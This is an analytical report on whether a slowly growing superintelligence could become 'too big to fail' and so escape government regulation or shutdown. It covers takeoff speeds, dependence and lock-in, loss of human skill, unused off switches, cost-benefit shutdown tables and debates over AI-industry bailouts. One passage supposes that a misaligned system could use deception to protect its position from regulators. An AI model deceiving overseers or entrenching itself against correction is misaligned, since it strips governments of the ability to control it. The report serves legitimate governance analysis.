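# Whether a slowly growing superintelligence could become too big to fail and escape government regulation

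## The claim, its terms and its five premises

A superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual work. Researchers disagree about whether anyone will build one and how long it would take to get there from roughly human-level AI, a period called the takeoff. Much of the fear is about a takeoff too fast for anyone to react to. Many people find a slow, visible takeoff reassuring because they expect governments to see the superintelligence coming and be able to stop it.

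The claim that such a system could become too big to fail contradicts that reasoning. During the years of slow growth, hospitals, banks, ministries and armies would rebuild their work around the system. A government might then find that restricting it would do more damage than the government was willing to cause. The phrase "too big to fail" comes from banking, where it describes a bank whose collapse would hurt the rest of the economy so badly that people expect the state to rescue it.

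A commenter on an online forum made the claim in nearly these words, in response to an allegory from February 2017. In the allegory, dwarves mine a precious metal at the risk of waking a monster under the mountain, much as AI developers might pursue profit at the risk of building something they cannot control. One dwarf hopes that the kings will step in. The mine owner who wants to hire him laughs at the idea, because the kings' armies need the metal and a king who held back his miners over a hypothetical monster would lose out to kings who did not.

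One commenter thought the monster was a poor analogy for some kinds of AI. This commenter had the impression that people generally agreed that a superintelligence visible and slow enough for governments to squelch was not much of a threat, and that the monster represented the sudden kind. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that a superintelligence could become "too big to fail", and so hard for a government to regulate, without any sudden leap. This second commenter cited the bank HSBC, none of whose officials went to prison after it laundered drug money, and added that a system good at making money and buying politicians would have time to grow slowly.

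These were hasty forum comments in a thread full of jokes about Tolkien, and the reply conflates several things. A bank whose managers stay out of prison is a different problem from a machine that people depend on too much to switch off, and the remedies differ too. But the reply challenged an assumption that other writers of the time also made, that slow progress and easy control go together. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay on whether AI developers should publish their findings, saw a benefit in openness if intelligence progresses very slowly and people control AIs easily, because openness would keep anyone from gaining too much power by owning the only AI. The essay then considered the possibility that progress is not slow and control is not easy. It left out the case where progress is slow but control is difficult, which is the case the too-big-to-fail claim is about.

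### Slow and rapid takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the vocabulary, classified takeoffs as fast (minutes, hours or days), moderate (months or years) or slow (decades or centuries). For questions about government, it is more useful to draw the line between months and years. A legislature often needs a year or more to pass a law, and a large company may need several years to rebuild its work around a new tool. This report calls a takeoff of days to months rapid, because it leaves time for neither, and a takeoff of years or decades slow.

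The labels for takeoff speed can easily be misleading. *Superintelligence FAQ* gives an illustrative timetable in which computers are as smart as rats in 2020, chimpanzees in 2035, the "village idiot" in 2050, the average human in 2054 and Einstein in 2055. By 2060 they are as far beyond Einstein as Einstein is beyond the village idiot. The FAQ contrasts this with a slow takeoff because it leaves people much less time to react. But if a fast takeoff takes days to months and a slow one takes years, the FAQ's six years from average human to superintelligence are a slow takeoff. Six years is one or two terms of office for a government, and plenty of time for a business to become dependent on a supplier.

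In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year (1.19 to the fourth power is roughly 2), while doubling in one year takes growth of 100 per cent. At 5 per cent a year, output takes about fourteen years to double. Even a slow takeoff would therefore feel fast to anyone living through it, because it includes several years of growth far above what the world economy is used to.

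Under Christiano's definition, a slow takeoff involves heavy adoption of AI before the fastest growth arrives, because AI cannot double world output unless firms and governments use it on a vast scale. The too-big-to-fail claim depends on such adoption. If a slow takeoff were defined only by elapsed time, ten years of secret laboratory work on a system with no users would count, even though nobody would depend on the result. Heavy adoption does not imply that one system does all the work, or that its users could not replace it.

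Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects a rapid takeoff, argued with Christiano over the test in a written exchange in 2021. He thought it overwhelmingly likely that no four-year doubling would come first. In his main forecast, growth stays at about 5 per cent a year until an AI system kills everyone. He reasoned that regulators and cautious institutions would keep weaker systems from changing the economy much. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference when bureaucracy takes up the rest of the time, and a working self-driving car earns nothing while officials keep it off the roads. He expected the dangerous system to be a research prototype, well ahead of any product on sale.

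If Yudkowsky is right, the too-big-to-fail claim does not apply. Nobody depends on a prototype, so nobody would hesitate to switch it off for fear of what its users would lose, though they might be unable to for other reasons. His main evidence is that humans and chimpanzees have similar brains but very different effects on the world. This is a single case, and the usual objection, which he quotes and rejects, is that evolution was never selecting for economic impact, whereas AI developers are. The disagreement matters because the claim is only about what would happen if the takeoff were slow, and is not evidence that a slow one will happen.

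One can also think a slow takeoff is likely without finding it reassuring. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* raises the possibility that a gradual or "soft" takeoff is the more likely kind, and one of its headings is "Rogue AIs can take off slowly".

### Four things the phrase can mean

Applied to an AI system or its maker, "too big to fail" can describe four kinds of reluctance on the part of a government.

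| Meaning | What the government does | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Rescued from bankruptcy (the banking sense) | Pays to keep an insolvent company alive | Regulate the company and attach conditions to the money |
| Too big to punish | Spares the company full legal sanctions for fear of the side effects | Supervise it, fine it, order it to change |
| Too embedded to switch off | Leaves a system running because its users cannot do without it for as long as a replacement would take | Order changes that keep the service up, and prepare a replacement |
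| Too strategic to restrain | Declines to limit a system or company for fear of falling behind a rival state | Agree limits with the rival, or restrict uses that have no bearing on the rivalry |

A rescue does not free a company from regulation. It may give the government more control, because managers who depend on public money are in a weak position to refuse its orders. But a rescue does create moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss, and this is a reason to worry about rescues even if regulators keep all their powers.

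A government can decline to prosecute a bank for what it did last year and still dictate what it does next year. This weakens the forum reply's use of HSBC. The fact that nobody went to prison is evidence that the state went easy on the company, but the argument requires evidence that the state could no longer control it.

How embedded a system is depends more on how long it would take to replace than on how many people use it. If a hundred million people used a writing assistant but could switch to a competitor within hours, a government could ban it and the public would mostly just complain. A system that scheduled surgery for forty hospitals and would take eighteen months to replace would be much harder to switch off, even though far fewer people used it. Economists use the term substitutability for how quickly and cheaply users can replace one product with another, and a system with low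 substitutability can be indispensable while it is still quite small.

A perfect domestic replacement would solve the hospitals' problem, but it might not reassure a government that fears a foreign rival. If the banned system was the best in the world and the replacement is only second best, the rival gains ground whatever happens to domestic users. The allegory's kings had this worry. They could have accepted living without the metal if the neighbouring kings had lacked it too. A system that is hard to ban for this reason may have very few users, perhaps a single defence ministry.

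The too-big-to-fail claim is most serious when a system is both embedded and strategic, because a government that orders restrictions on it would then lose out both at home and abroad. Rescues and lenient prosecutions are useful mainly as evidence of how governments behave when acting would cause them large losses.

### Whether a model, a company or an industry holds the status

It also matters whether governments cannot do without one model (a particular trained system), the company that built and runs it, or the whole industry that builds such models.

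A company is generally more likely than a single model to become too big to fail, because it keeps its contracts, staff, computing equipment and customer records when it replaces its models. Developers replace their frontier models (the most capable available at a given time) with newer ones, and users lose little if the successor does the same jobs. A model could become hard to remove, however, if customers had spent years fitting their procedures to its particular behavior, or if it was running long tasks that no successor could take over partway through.

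The industry can be too big to fail even when no company in it is. Suppose there are five developers whose customers can all move to a competitor within a week. A government could close any one of them with little disruption if the other four had enough spare computing capacity, but it could not close all five. The government's power therefore depends on what has gone wrong. If the fault is confined to one model, the order only has to cover that model, and competition limits the disruption. But if all five developers train their systems in similar ways and all five systems show the same dangerous tendency, the order has to cover every developer at once, and the customers have nowhere to go. A healthy competitive market would then have led regulators to overestimate what they could do.

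### Two test cases

Suppose a developer goes bankrupt. The government offers no money, the shareholders lose everything, and a competitor buys the model, the computing equipment and the customer contracts. The next morning the service runs as before.

The developer was not too big to fail in the banking sense, since the state let it fail. The model may well have been too embedded to switch off, which may be why someone paid for it. Insolvency removed the owner but left the system in place, so market forces would not have removed a dangerous system. Any concerns regulators had about the model would remain, and they would now have to raise them with the new owner. The case is harder without a private buyer. The state might take over the service itself, as it might a failed water company, and leave the shareholders with nothing. It would then have rescued the model but not the company, and would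 be operating the system it was supposed to regulate.

Now suppose a government bans the leading model of a financially healthy developer. The developer withdraws the model and survives without help on its other products, while customers complain and switch. The government has shown that, at least at that moment and in that country, the model was neither too embedded to switch off nor too strategic to restrain.

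Small changes to the second case alter the verdict. If the ban exempts hospitals and the army, the model was too embedded or too strategic to ban for those users, and the exemptions in effect mark the limits of the government's power. If the developer brings back almost the same model a month later under a new name, the government has banned little more than a name. If the government can enforce the ban only because another company sells a comparable model, the result is better evidence about that market than about the government's resolve.

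A government can therefore let an AI company fail and still be unable to stop its model, or stop the model without doing the company much harm. Evidence about bailouts cannot settle whether a superintelligence would escape regulation, though it may help show how governments weigh costs.

### What counts as effective regulation

Regulation is effective if it changes what a system or its operator does and includes the power to stop the system. One can test a rule by asking whether the operator would have behaved differently without it. A fine that a company treats as a cost of doing business fails this test, however large it is, and so does a licensing law under which every important applicant gets a waiver.

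A government that has the power to shut down a system can regulate effectively without ever using it, as long as the operator believes that it would. Growing dependence on the system weakens that belief. Once everybody knows that a shutdown would halt payments across the country, an official who threatens one is bluffing. Milder orders, such as an order to limit what the system can do or to admit inspectors, may then lose force too. If the only penalty for refusing them is a shutdown that nobody expects, the operator can choose whether to comply.

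A system could escape regulation altogether by becoming expensive to switch off, but only if the government has no other means of pressure. Most governments can also fine the owners, prosecute managers, refuse public contracts or put an administrator in charge of the company while the service keeps running. The definition doesn't settle whether these measures still work against a company that the state depends on, so that has to be judged from real cases.

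### The five premises

Spelled out, the claim rests on five premises:

1. Capability and adoption can grow over years without a jump.
2. The cost of restricting the system rises with adoption.
3. High cost makes governments refrain from effective regulation, and not only from the harshest sanctions.
4. The system, or those who profit from it, can defend the position.
5. Governments do not act before the system reaches that position.

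A simple calculation shows how the parts of the argument fit together. Let *p* be the chance that the system does serious harm if the government leaves it alone, *H* the size of that harm, and *C* the intervention cost, meaning what the government and its public would lose by restricting the system or switching it off. A government that simply weighed the two would intervene when *p* × *H* is larger than *C*. Suppose, with invented figures, that the harm would be 1,000 billion dollars and its probability is 5 per cent, so the expected harm is 50 billion. If switching the system off would cost 10 billion in its second year on the market, the government should do it. If adoption has pushed the cost to 80 billion by the eighth year, the government should leave the system running, even though it is no safer than before.

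The example assumes that growth is gradual enough for adoption to build up, that the cost of intervening rises with adoption, and that the government does not act in the second year. If officials had acted while a shutdown still cost 10 billion, they would never have faced the 80 billion cost. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* argues that the possibility of existential risk rules out a purely reactive approach, and it suggests coordination among the leading developers, possibly through a project that major governments would set up. If a government followed this advice early enough, the premise about delay would be false. Yudkowsky doubted that governments react to new dangers as worried observers imagine they will. He gave the example of Covid, when rich countries had mostly secured their own vaccines and were not scrambling to build more factories. That is one impression of one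 emergency, but it suggests that a government can see a danger without acting on it.

The premise about governments holding back is the most demanding, because it has to cover measures milder than a shutdown. The 80 billion is the cost of switching the system off. A rule that bars the system from certain tasks, or makes the operator keep a human in charge of them, might cost 15 billion and still prevent most of the harm. A government that found a shutdown too expensive would have good reason to choose the rule. The claim therefore holds only if the milder measures are also too expensive, too weak, or unenforceable because no credible threat backs them.

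The other reason is the size of the harm. If *H* stands for human extinction, or anything near it, even a small probability outweighs almost any economic cost, and a government that believed in the danger should accept a deep recession to avoid it. So the claim also requires officials to doubt the danger, or to care more about a certain loss this year than an uncertain one later. Both are plausible. Voters would notice a payment system blackout the same afternoon and know whom to blame, but they would give officials little credit for preventing a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends on a gap between what a government should do and what its officials have reason to do, and clear evidence of danger might close that gap.

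The premise about defence determines how long the immunity lasts. Dependence alone could be temporary, because a government that could not switch a system off today might pay for alternatives, move its own offices to them, and be free to act in three years. To preserve the immunity, the system or its beneficiaries would have to prevent that through lobbying, better products, contracts that are hard to leave or, in the case of a misaligned system, deception. The forum commenter assumed that the human beneficiaries would be enough, arguing that an AI that managed money well for Goldman Sachs would not need to understand politics because other people at the bank could handle the politicians.

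The claim requires all five premises to hold, so it is easier to doubt than it sounds in a one-sentence summary. If each premise had an 80 per cent chance of holding and they were independent, the chance that all five hold would be about 33 per cent. But they are probably not independent. Companies that can defend an established position can also use their influence to delay early regulation, and a government that is unwilling to act later because the losses would be large may well have held back earlier over smaller losses. If the premises tend to hold together, the combined chance is higher than 33 per cent.

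If all five premises hold, governments cannot effectively regulate the system. A catastrophe also requires either that the system be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers and users did not intend, or that people misuse it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes the danger that a misaligned AI overpowers humanity from the danger that the people who control a superintelligence use it to take over. Immunity from regulation could lead to either. A company whose system no government dares to regulate has gained a kind of political power, even if the system does exactly what its owners tell it to do. The commenter who thought a slowly growing superintelligence could be governed partly agreed, conceding that it could still cause mass unemployment or leave its owners with almost all the world's resources.

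There is also disagreement about how likely a misaligned system is to do harm. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* observes that experts who give very different odds of catastrophe tend to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with abilities as broad as a human's) would probably use its power against human welfare. The essay uses evolutionary biology and game theory to question this assumption. If its doubts are sound, a superintelligence beyond the reach of regulators might be harmless. But governments would discover any error in them only after losing the means to correct the system.

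## Why dependence makes intervention more expensive

The second premise of the too-big-to-fail claim is that withdrawing a system becomes harder and more disruptive each year, because people redesign their work around it and lose the ability to manage without it. For example, a hospital can try an AI scheduling system for a month and drop it with little trouble. After eight years, the hospital will have reorganised its wards around the system's timetables and stopped training human schedulers, and most of its former schedulers will have retired. Switching the system off would then require the hospital to rebuild its scheduling department while patients wait.

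The technology scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in 1980. He wrote that people know too little about a young technology's harms to justify controlling it, and that by the time the harms are apparent, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution, and by the time it was obvious, change had become difficult (Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). Collingridge blamed interdependence, because changing a mature technology means changing many others along with it.

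Collingridge called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its "control cost", which is similar to intervention cost for AI. He thought some technologies had high control costs from the beginning because they took years to build, came in large units, and needed a lot of capital and special infrastructure. Genus and Stirling list nuclear power and the American space shuttle among his cases.

His dilemma fits AI imperfectly. Croy objects that ignorance comes in degrees, and that the effects of the electric car were far easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the car were in 1908. People have been warning about superintelligence for years, though no one has built one yet. Governments have these predictions but no agreed estimate of how likely they are to come true, and they may wait for one while the cost of acting rises.

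### From adoption to dependence

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur explained why users tend to gather around one technology. He imagined buyers who arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a buyer who prefers technology A values it at 10 and technology B at 6, and that each earlier adoption adds 0.1 to a technology's value. If enough buyers who prefer B happen to arrive early and put it more than 40 adoptions ahead, even this buyer chooses B. Every later buyer does too, so B's lead can only grow. Arthur called this lock-in. Once B is 100 adoptions ahead, a government would need a subsidy of more than 6 to get this buyer to choose A. At 200 ahead, it would need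 more than 16.

Arthur (1989) concluded in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that standard taxes and subsidies could not easily change a locked-in outcome. But a government has stronger tools. Arthur gave the example of an island where drivers choose which side of the road to use. Once nearly everyone drives on the left, paying a few people to move to the right is useless, but the government could order everyone to switch on the same morning. Because gentle measures don't work against lock-in, a government that wants to change the outcome has to use drastic ones, which tend to be more expensive.

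A system could be the best on the market and still be too embedded to switch off. Some economists doubt that lock-in matters much. A sceptical account on the legal website FindLaw uses the term only when people stay with an inferior product despite knowing of a better one they could switch to without great expense. Such cases may well be rare, but the too-big-to-fail claim does not depend on them.

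Arthur's model covers only the choice of a product, but leaving is expensive for a real organisation because it has rebuilt its business around that product. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes this rebuilding at companies that use AI to write software. They fit their procedures, tests, tools, knowledge bases and staff training to one AI platform, which makes moving to another technically difficult and unattractive. A company could try to avoid this by keeping its old procedures, but it would miss most of the benefit. Schieferdecker draws on earlier research about general-purpose technologies to argue that large productivity gains come only after a company reorganises. If so, the reorganisation that makes a system valuable also makes it hard to remove. Her argument is conceptual, and she doesn't measure how much anyone would lose without the platform.

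Suppliers may speed up the growth of dependence. Collingridge noticed that energy planners built enough capacity to meet the high demand they expected, and that consumers then adjusted to the plentiful supply, which created that demand. AI companies that build data centres for future customers could create demand in a similar way if they cut prices to fill them.

### Losing the ability to go back

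An organisation that has redesigned its work can still return to the old methods if enough of its people remember them. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how that ability disappears. The model tracks human skill, *S* (*H* in the paper), and the share of tasks people delegate to AI, *D*. The AI's capability, *K*, stays fixed. All three range from 0 to 1.

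d*S*/d*t* = α(*S* + ε)(1 − *S*)(1 − *D*) − β*SD*

d*D*/d*t* = γ(*K* − *S*)(1 − *D*)*D* + δ*D*²(1 − *D*)

In the first equation, people gain skill by learning and lose it by forgetting. They learn at a rate α, but only from the tasks they still do themselves (1 − *D*). They learn slowly when they have little skill to build on and again when they are close to mastery. The small number ε lets a person with no skill start learning. People forget at a rate β, and they forget more as they delegate more.

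In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when their colleagues are delegating. γ sets the speed of the first effect, and δ sets the strength of the second. The two equations form a feedback loop in which people's loss of skill widens the AI's advantage, so they delegate more, practise less, and lose more skill.

As long as *K* is below 1, the system has two stable end states, and which one a society reaches depends on where it starts. In one, people keep all their skill and delegate nothing, and in the other, they delegate everything and have no skill left.

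To find a threshold, Park and colleagues simulated groups of 100 people with random variation. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when *K* was below 0.80, but was 0.59 at a *K* of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95. They put the threshold at about 0.85, where skill falls most steeply. Changing the other settings moved it between roughly 0.82 and 0.92.

Park and colleagues do not measure the loss from intervention, but their results can be used to estimate it roughly. If AI of capability *K* disappears and people of skill *S* have to take over, the loss is about *K* − *S*. That loss is 0.26 when *K* is 0.85 and 0.74 when *K* is 0.90, so a small improvement in the AI would nearly triple it. A government watching the AI's steady progress might not notice the increase until it tried to intervene.

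The simulations also suggest that a more reliable AI makes dependence worse, leaving its users less prepared to do without it. With *K* at 0.9 and an AI that never failed, skill settled at 0.127. When the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, skill settled at 0.346, because the failures forced people to practise.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has observed the threshold, and call it a hypothesis derived from the model. They say current evidence supports the rates at which people lose skills but not the sudden collapse. The two equations alone do not produce a threshold at 0.85, because in them the skilled state remains stable until *K* reaches 1. That figure comes from the simulations, where chance pushes people into the dependent state earlier. The simulated people also start with a skill of about 0.8, so an AI at 0.85 is better than most of them from the first day, and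 a different starting point might well move the threshold.

The evidence about lost skills is also thin. Park and colleagues took their forgetting rates from earlier studies. In one, 19 endoscopists who had worked with AI for twelve weeks found precancerous growths at a 21 per cent lower rate without it. In another, students who had used GPT-4 freely for four sessions scored 17 per cent lower than other students in an exam without it, while students whose version gave hints instead of answers showed no decline. These declines are warning signs, but Park and colleagues fitted one rate to one result in each case, and almost any model of forgetting can fit a single result.

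The paper is inconsistent about how hard the loss is to reverse. For people who start from no skill and stop using AI altogether, it gives a recovery time of about 78 time units in one place and about 2,000 in another. Solving the first equation with the paper's values (α = 0.05, ε = 0.01) gives about 92 units to get back to half of full skill. The figure of 2,000 equals 1/(αε), which doesn't account for people learning faster once they have relearned the basics. The warning that a society might need centuries to recover from a decade of delegation seems to rest on this larger figure. If the smaller figures are right, recovery is slow but possible, and a government could plan for it.

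Even if people can eventually relearn the work, a slow recovery makes a shutdown more harmful because the damage lasts until they do. The model supports this modest conclusion much better than it supports the threshold.

### An off switch that nobody uses

People who are not worried about AI often point out that computers have off switches. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, agree that shutting a system down is often practical and effective. It works if operators can spot the danger in time, trace it to machines they can reach, and stop those machines without creating a greater hazard. When people depend on a system, stopping it can create that greater hazard, even if operators have spotted the danger and can reach the machines.

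Suppose a central bank has the legal power and the physical means to switch off an AI system that checks payments for fraud. No other system can handle the volume, and the bank has only forty trained investigators, down from four thousand. The governor leaves the system on because switching it off would either stop the payments or let the fraud through.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the nominal right to withdraw a task from an AI from the practical ability to do so. A central bank that buys an AI system keeps its formal authority to stop using it, but fewer people and machines could take over the work the next morning. An audit that only checked whether the system could be switched off would miss this loss of backup.

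A backup system is useful in a shutdown only if it is independent of the fault that made the shutdown necessary. Extra copies of the same AI protect the bank against a broken server, but they would share any dangerous tendency, and they give the authorities more systems to turn off. The disruption will vary greatly from case to case, and some evidence about its size comes from cases where governments cut off AI systems already in use.

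### Why users stop believing the threat

A government might try to prevent dependence by announcing that it will shut down any dangerous system, no matter who relies on it. Users who believed the announcement would have a reason to keep their old methods usable. But if they haven't kept them usable, the government may no longer want to carry out its threat. Economists call a policy time-inconsistent when a government has good reason to announce it but later has good reason to abandon it.

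Farhi and Tirole (2012) analysed this problem in banking in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*. In their model, banks borrow for short periods and invest for long ones, which lets them grow but means they urgently need new loans in a crisis. The central bank can rescue them by lowering interest rates. Part of the cost is the same however many banks are in trouble, because low rates also finance bad projects elsewhere and encourage more risky borrowing later.

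A central bank would not incur that fixed cost to save two or three banks. But if all the banks have taken the same risk, Farhi and Tirole write that it has "little choice but intervening", meaning a rescue. Bankers can predict this. A cautious bank earns less than its competitors in good years and gets little reward in bad ones, so they all take the same risk.

With AI, the equivalent of a rescue is leaving a dangerous system running. This risks disaster, and the risk may be about the same whether ten hospitals depend on the system or a thousand. But the disruption that the government avoids by leaving it on grows with every hospital. So a government might switch off a system that ten hospitals use but leave the same system running once a thousand use it.

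A hospital might spend 3 a year to keep a manual backup and stand to lose 50 in a shutdown without one (the figures are again invented). If its managers put the chance of a shutdown this year at 10 per cent, the expected loss without a backup is 5, so the backup is worth keeping. If they learn that every other hospital has scrapped its backup, they may lower their estimate to 1 per cent. The expected loss is then 0.5, and they scrap theirs too. Each hospital that scraps its backup makes a shutdown less likely, which gives the next hospital more reason to do the same.

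Farhi and Tirole found that breaking up large banks would achieve nothing in their model, because the problem is that everyone takes the same risk. Splitting up an AI company would likewise do little if the new companies' customers all depended on similar systems. Farhi and Tirole recommended limits on short-term borrowing that apply before any crisis, aimed at the banks the state would be most tempted to save.

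The comparison with banking is imperfect because Farhi and Tirole's result depends on the central bank having only tools that it cannot aim precisely at the banks in trouble. A government that restricts an AI system can make exceptions. It could cut off advertisers immediately and hospitals two years later, which would keep the threat of restriction believable for most users. But hospital managers may scrap their backup just to save 3 a year, without considering government policy at all.

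### When intervention stops being worth the cost

A year-by-year example shows how intervention can become too costly for a government that waits. As before, the government should intervene when the probability of disaster times the harm it would cause exceeds the cost of intervention. The probability is now the officials' own estimate, because that is all they can act on.

In this illustration, which is not a forecast, the harm is 1,000. Officials put its probability at 1 per cent in year 0 and raise their estimate by one percentage point a year. A shutdown costs 2 in year 0, and the cost doubles every year.

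| Year | Believed probability | Expected harm | Cost of shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 | 2 |
| 1 | 2% | 20 | 4 |
| 2 | 3% | 30 | 8 |
| 3 | 4% | 40 | 16 |
| 4 | 5% | 50 | 32 |
| 5 | 6% | 60 | 64 |
| 6 | 7% | 70 | 128 |
| 7 | 8% | 80 | 256 |

A government that followed the rule from the start would shut the system down in year 0, when the expected harm is five times the cost. Suppose officials instead wait until the probability reaches 6 per cent, perhaps because they distrust small estimates or because a court would demand stronger evidence. That happens in year 5, when the expected harm is 60 and the cost is 64. They are one year too late, and under the rule they should leave the system on, even though it is more dangerous than ever.

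The rising cost is half of the reason, and the other half is that officials wait for evidence while it rises, as in Collingridge's dilemma. If they had been willing to act at 5 per cent, they would have shut the system down in year 4, at a cost of 32.

Slowing the growth of dependence gives the government much more time to intervene than a one-off saving does. If every cost is half as large, a shutdown remains worthwhile until year 7. If the cost doubles every two years instead of every year, a shutdown remains worthwhile until year 13. It therefore matters whether the cost of intervention can be kept low.

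The rule assumes that a shutdown removes the whole danger, but it would not if a rival country kept a similar system running. If a shutdown averted only 60 per cent of the expected harm, it would already fail the test in year 4, with a benefit of 30 against a cost of 32. A government therefore has less time to shut down a system that is both embedded and strategic than one that is only embedded.

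### Harm can grow too

The example keeps the harm fixed at 1,000 while the system spreads through the economy. This assumption favors the too-big-to-fail claim, because the harm could grow as the system spreads. A fault in a system that runs one warehouse disrupts one company. If the same system runs power grids, telephone networks and food deliveries, a fault could disrupt them all at once. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how such failures can spread when a power outage stops telephones from working, which then prevents repair crews from coordinating.

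If the harm in the example grew by 20 per cent a year, a shutdown would remain worthwhile until year 8, and a government that waited for 6 per cent would act in time. If the harm doubled every year along with the cost, a shutdown would always be worthwhile. A shutdown therefore stops being worthwhile only if its cost grows faster than the expected harm.

Whether the harm grows with adoption depends on the kind of disaster. Harm from a breakdown does, because it reaches people through the services they depend on, but harm from misuse may not. A terrorist who gets help designing a pathogen needs only one copy of the system, so it matters little how many hospitals use it for scheduling. The same goes for a misaligned superintelligence that could kill everyone from a single data centre. In those cases the harm is about as large in year 0 as in year 10, and only the cost of intervening rises.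 But if the threat is extinction, a high cost should deter officials only if they doubt the danger.

The cost of a shutdown cannot double for ever, either. By year 9 in the example, it would reach 1,024, more than the cost of the disaster itself. Adoption slows once most possible users have the system, and the cost should level off too. If it stopped at 128 in year 6 while officials went on raising their estimate, a shutdown would become worthwhile again in year 12, when the expected harm reaches 130. The system would have been too expensive to switch off for seven years, which is long enough for a disaster, but it would not be permanently immune from shutdown.

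Wide adoption can make a system easier to replace. A large market attracts competitors, who have an incentive to copy the leading product and help its customers switch. Arthur deliberately left this out of his model, in which nobody owns a technology or sets its price. If competitors keep up, the second premise would fail for that system, though it might still hold for the industry.

Governments can also take measures short of a shutdown, such as ordering an operator to cut a system's access to certain tools, isolate it from other networks, or install automatic limits that are triggered by warning signs before anyone understands the fault. Suppose such a measure averts half the harm at a quarter of the cost of a shutdown. In year 5, when a shutdown is no longer worth its cost, the measure averts an expected harm of 30 and costs 16. It remains worthwhile until year 7, or indefinitely if the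 cost of a shutdown levels off at 128.

This is a serious objection, but it depends on finding a measure that costs little relative to the harm it averts. A rule that averted only a tenth of the harm for the same quarter of a full shutdown's cost would stop being worth its cost in year 3, two years before a full shutdown would. For a misaligned superintelligence, nobody knows what share of the harm a partial restriction would avert.

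## Whether AI companies are already too big to fail financially

Government restrictions on an AI company hurt its users and may also cost its shareholders and lenders money. If those losses are large enough, the government might hold back to protect the wider economy, even if every user could switch to another model the same day. AI companies would then be too big to fail in roughly the sense first applied to banks. By late 2026, the industry was probably big enough for its collapse to do serious economic damage, but the case that any single developer was that important is much weaker.

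### The backstop remark and what followed

On 5 November 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said in an interview that the federal government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would let companies finance chips for data centres. The interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, and she replied, "Exactly." US Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) quotes the exchange in a letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Under such a backstop, the government promises to repay lenders if the borrower can't, so lenders charge less interest and taxpayers bear the loss if the chips don't earn enough.

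Altman retracted the remark the next day. He wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres, and that if it made mistakes it couldn't fix, it should fail. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that there would be no federal bailout of AI.

Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger* calls Friar's suggestion "misunderstood", but OpenAI had made similar requests in writing nine days before the interview. It had asked the White House to extend a 35 per cent tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres, and to offer manufacturers grants, loans or loan guarantees. Warren noticed that Altman had declined guarantees for OpenAI's own data centres but had not rejected industry-wide guarantees, which would benefit OpenAI anyway. She supports such help for critical industries in general, but she made the usual moral hazard objection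 that taxpayers would take the risk while executives and investors kept the profits.

Warren also estimated that OpenAI's spending commitments, about $1.4 trillion over eight years, exceeded its expected revenue by up to $300 billion. Her estimate counts revenue only from 2028, and adding the $90 billion that OpenAI expected for 2026 and 2027 would reduce the gap to $210 billion. But revenue also has to pay for salaries and other expenses outside the commitments, so the real gap could well be larger.

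In August 2026, Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, asked whether AI was becoming another sector that was too big to fail. He worried that when investment is this concentrated, one sector's troubles can spread to the whole economy (Stanciuc, 2026, *Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming ‘too big to fail’*).

Democrats in Congress tried to rule out a rescue in advance. In October, Maxine Waters, Greg Casar and eleven other members of the House introduced a resolution against bailing out insolvent AI companies. In November, Senator Adam Schiff published a *Wall Street Journal* article, "No AI Company Is Too Big to Fail", and planned his own resolution, as Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026) reports. Common Dreams' *We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself* quotes a draft of the House resolution, which would refuse failing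 companies "exceptional regulatory support" as well as money. This is a sensible addition, because a government can also help a company by relaxing the rules for it.

The House resolution has no legal force. Even a binding promise might not survive a crisis, as Farhi and Tirole's work on banking suggests.

### Applying the yardstick for banks

Bank regulators have a standard method for deciding which banks would do the most damage if they failed. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, scores large banks on five equally weighted indicators. Banks with high scores must hold extra capital, which is owners' money that can absorb losses. The committee does not score AI companies, but each indicator has a rough equivalent for them.

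| Indicator | For a bank | For an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Loans and other assets | Investment, share of output, stock-market value |
| Interconnectedness | Debts to other financial firms and claims on them | Loans, guarantees and shareholdings among chipmakers, cloud companies and developers |
| Substitutability | Payments and other services that customers would need to find elsewhere | How quickly users can move to another model, cloud or chip |
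| Complexity | Derivatives and assets that are hard to value | Commitments that do not appear on the balance sheet |
| Cross-border activity | Foreign claims and debts | Foreign shareholders and lenders |

The AI industry is large. Townhall says, without giving a source, that it makes up about 3.6 per cent of the American economy, and puts the industry's investment in 2026 at almost $1 trillion. Since $1 trillion is about 3 per cent of American output, both figures may mostly measure spending on data centres and equipment. AI companies' own output could be a much smaller share of the economy.

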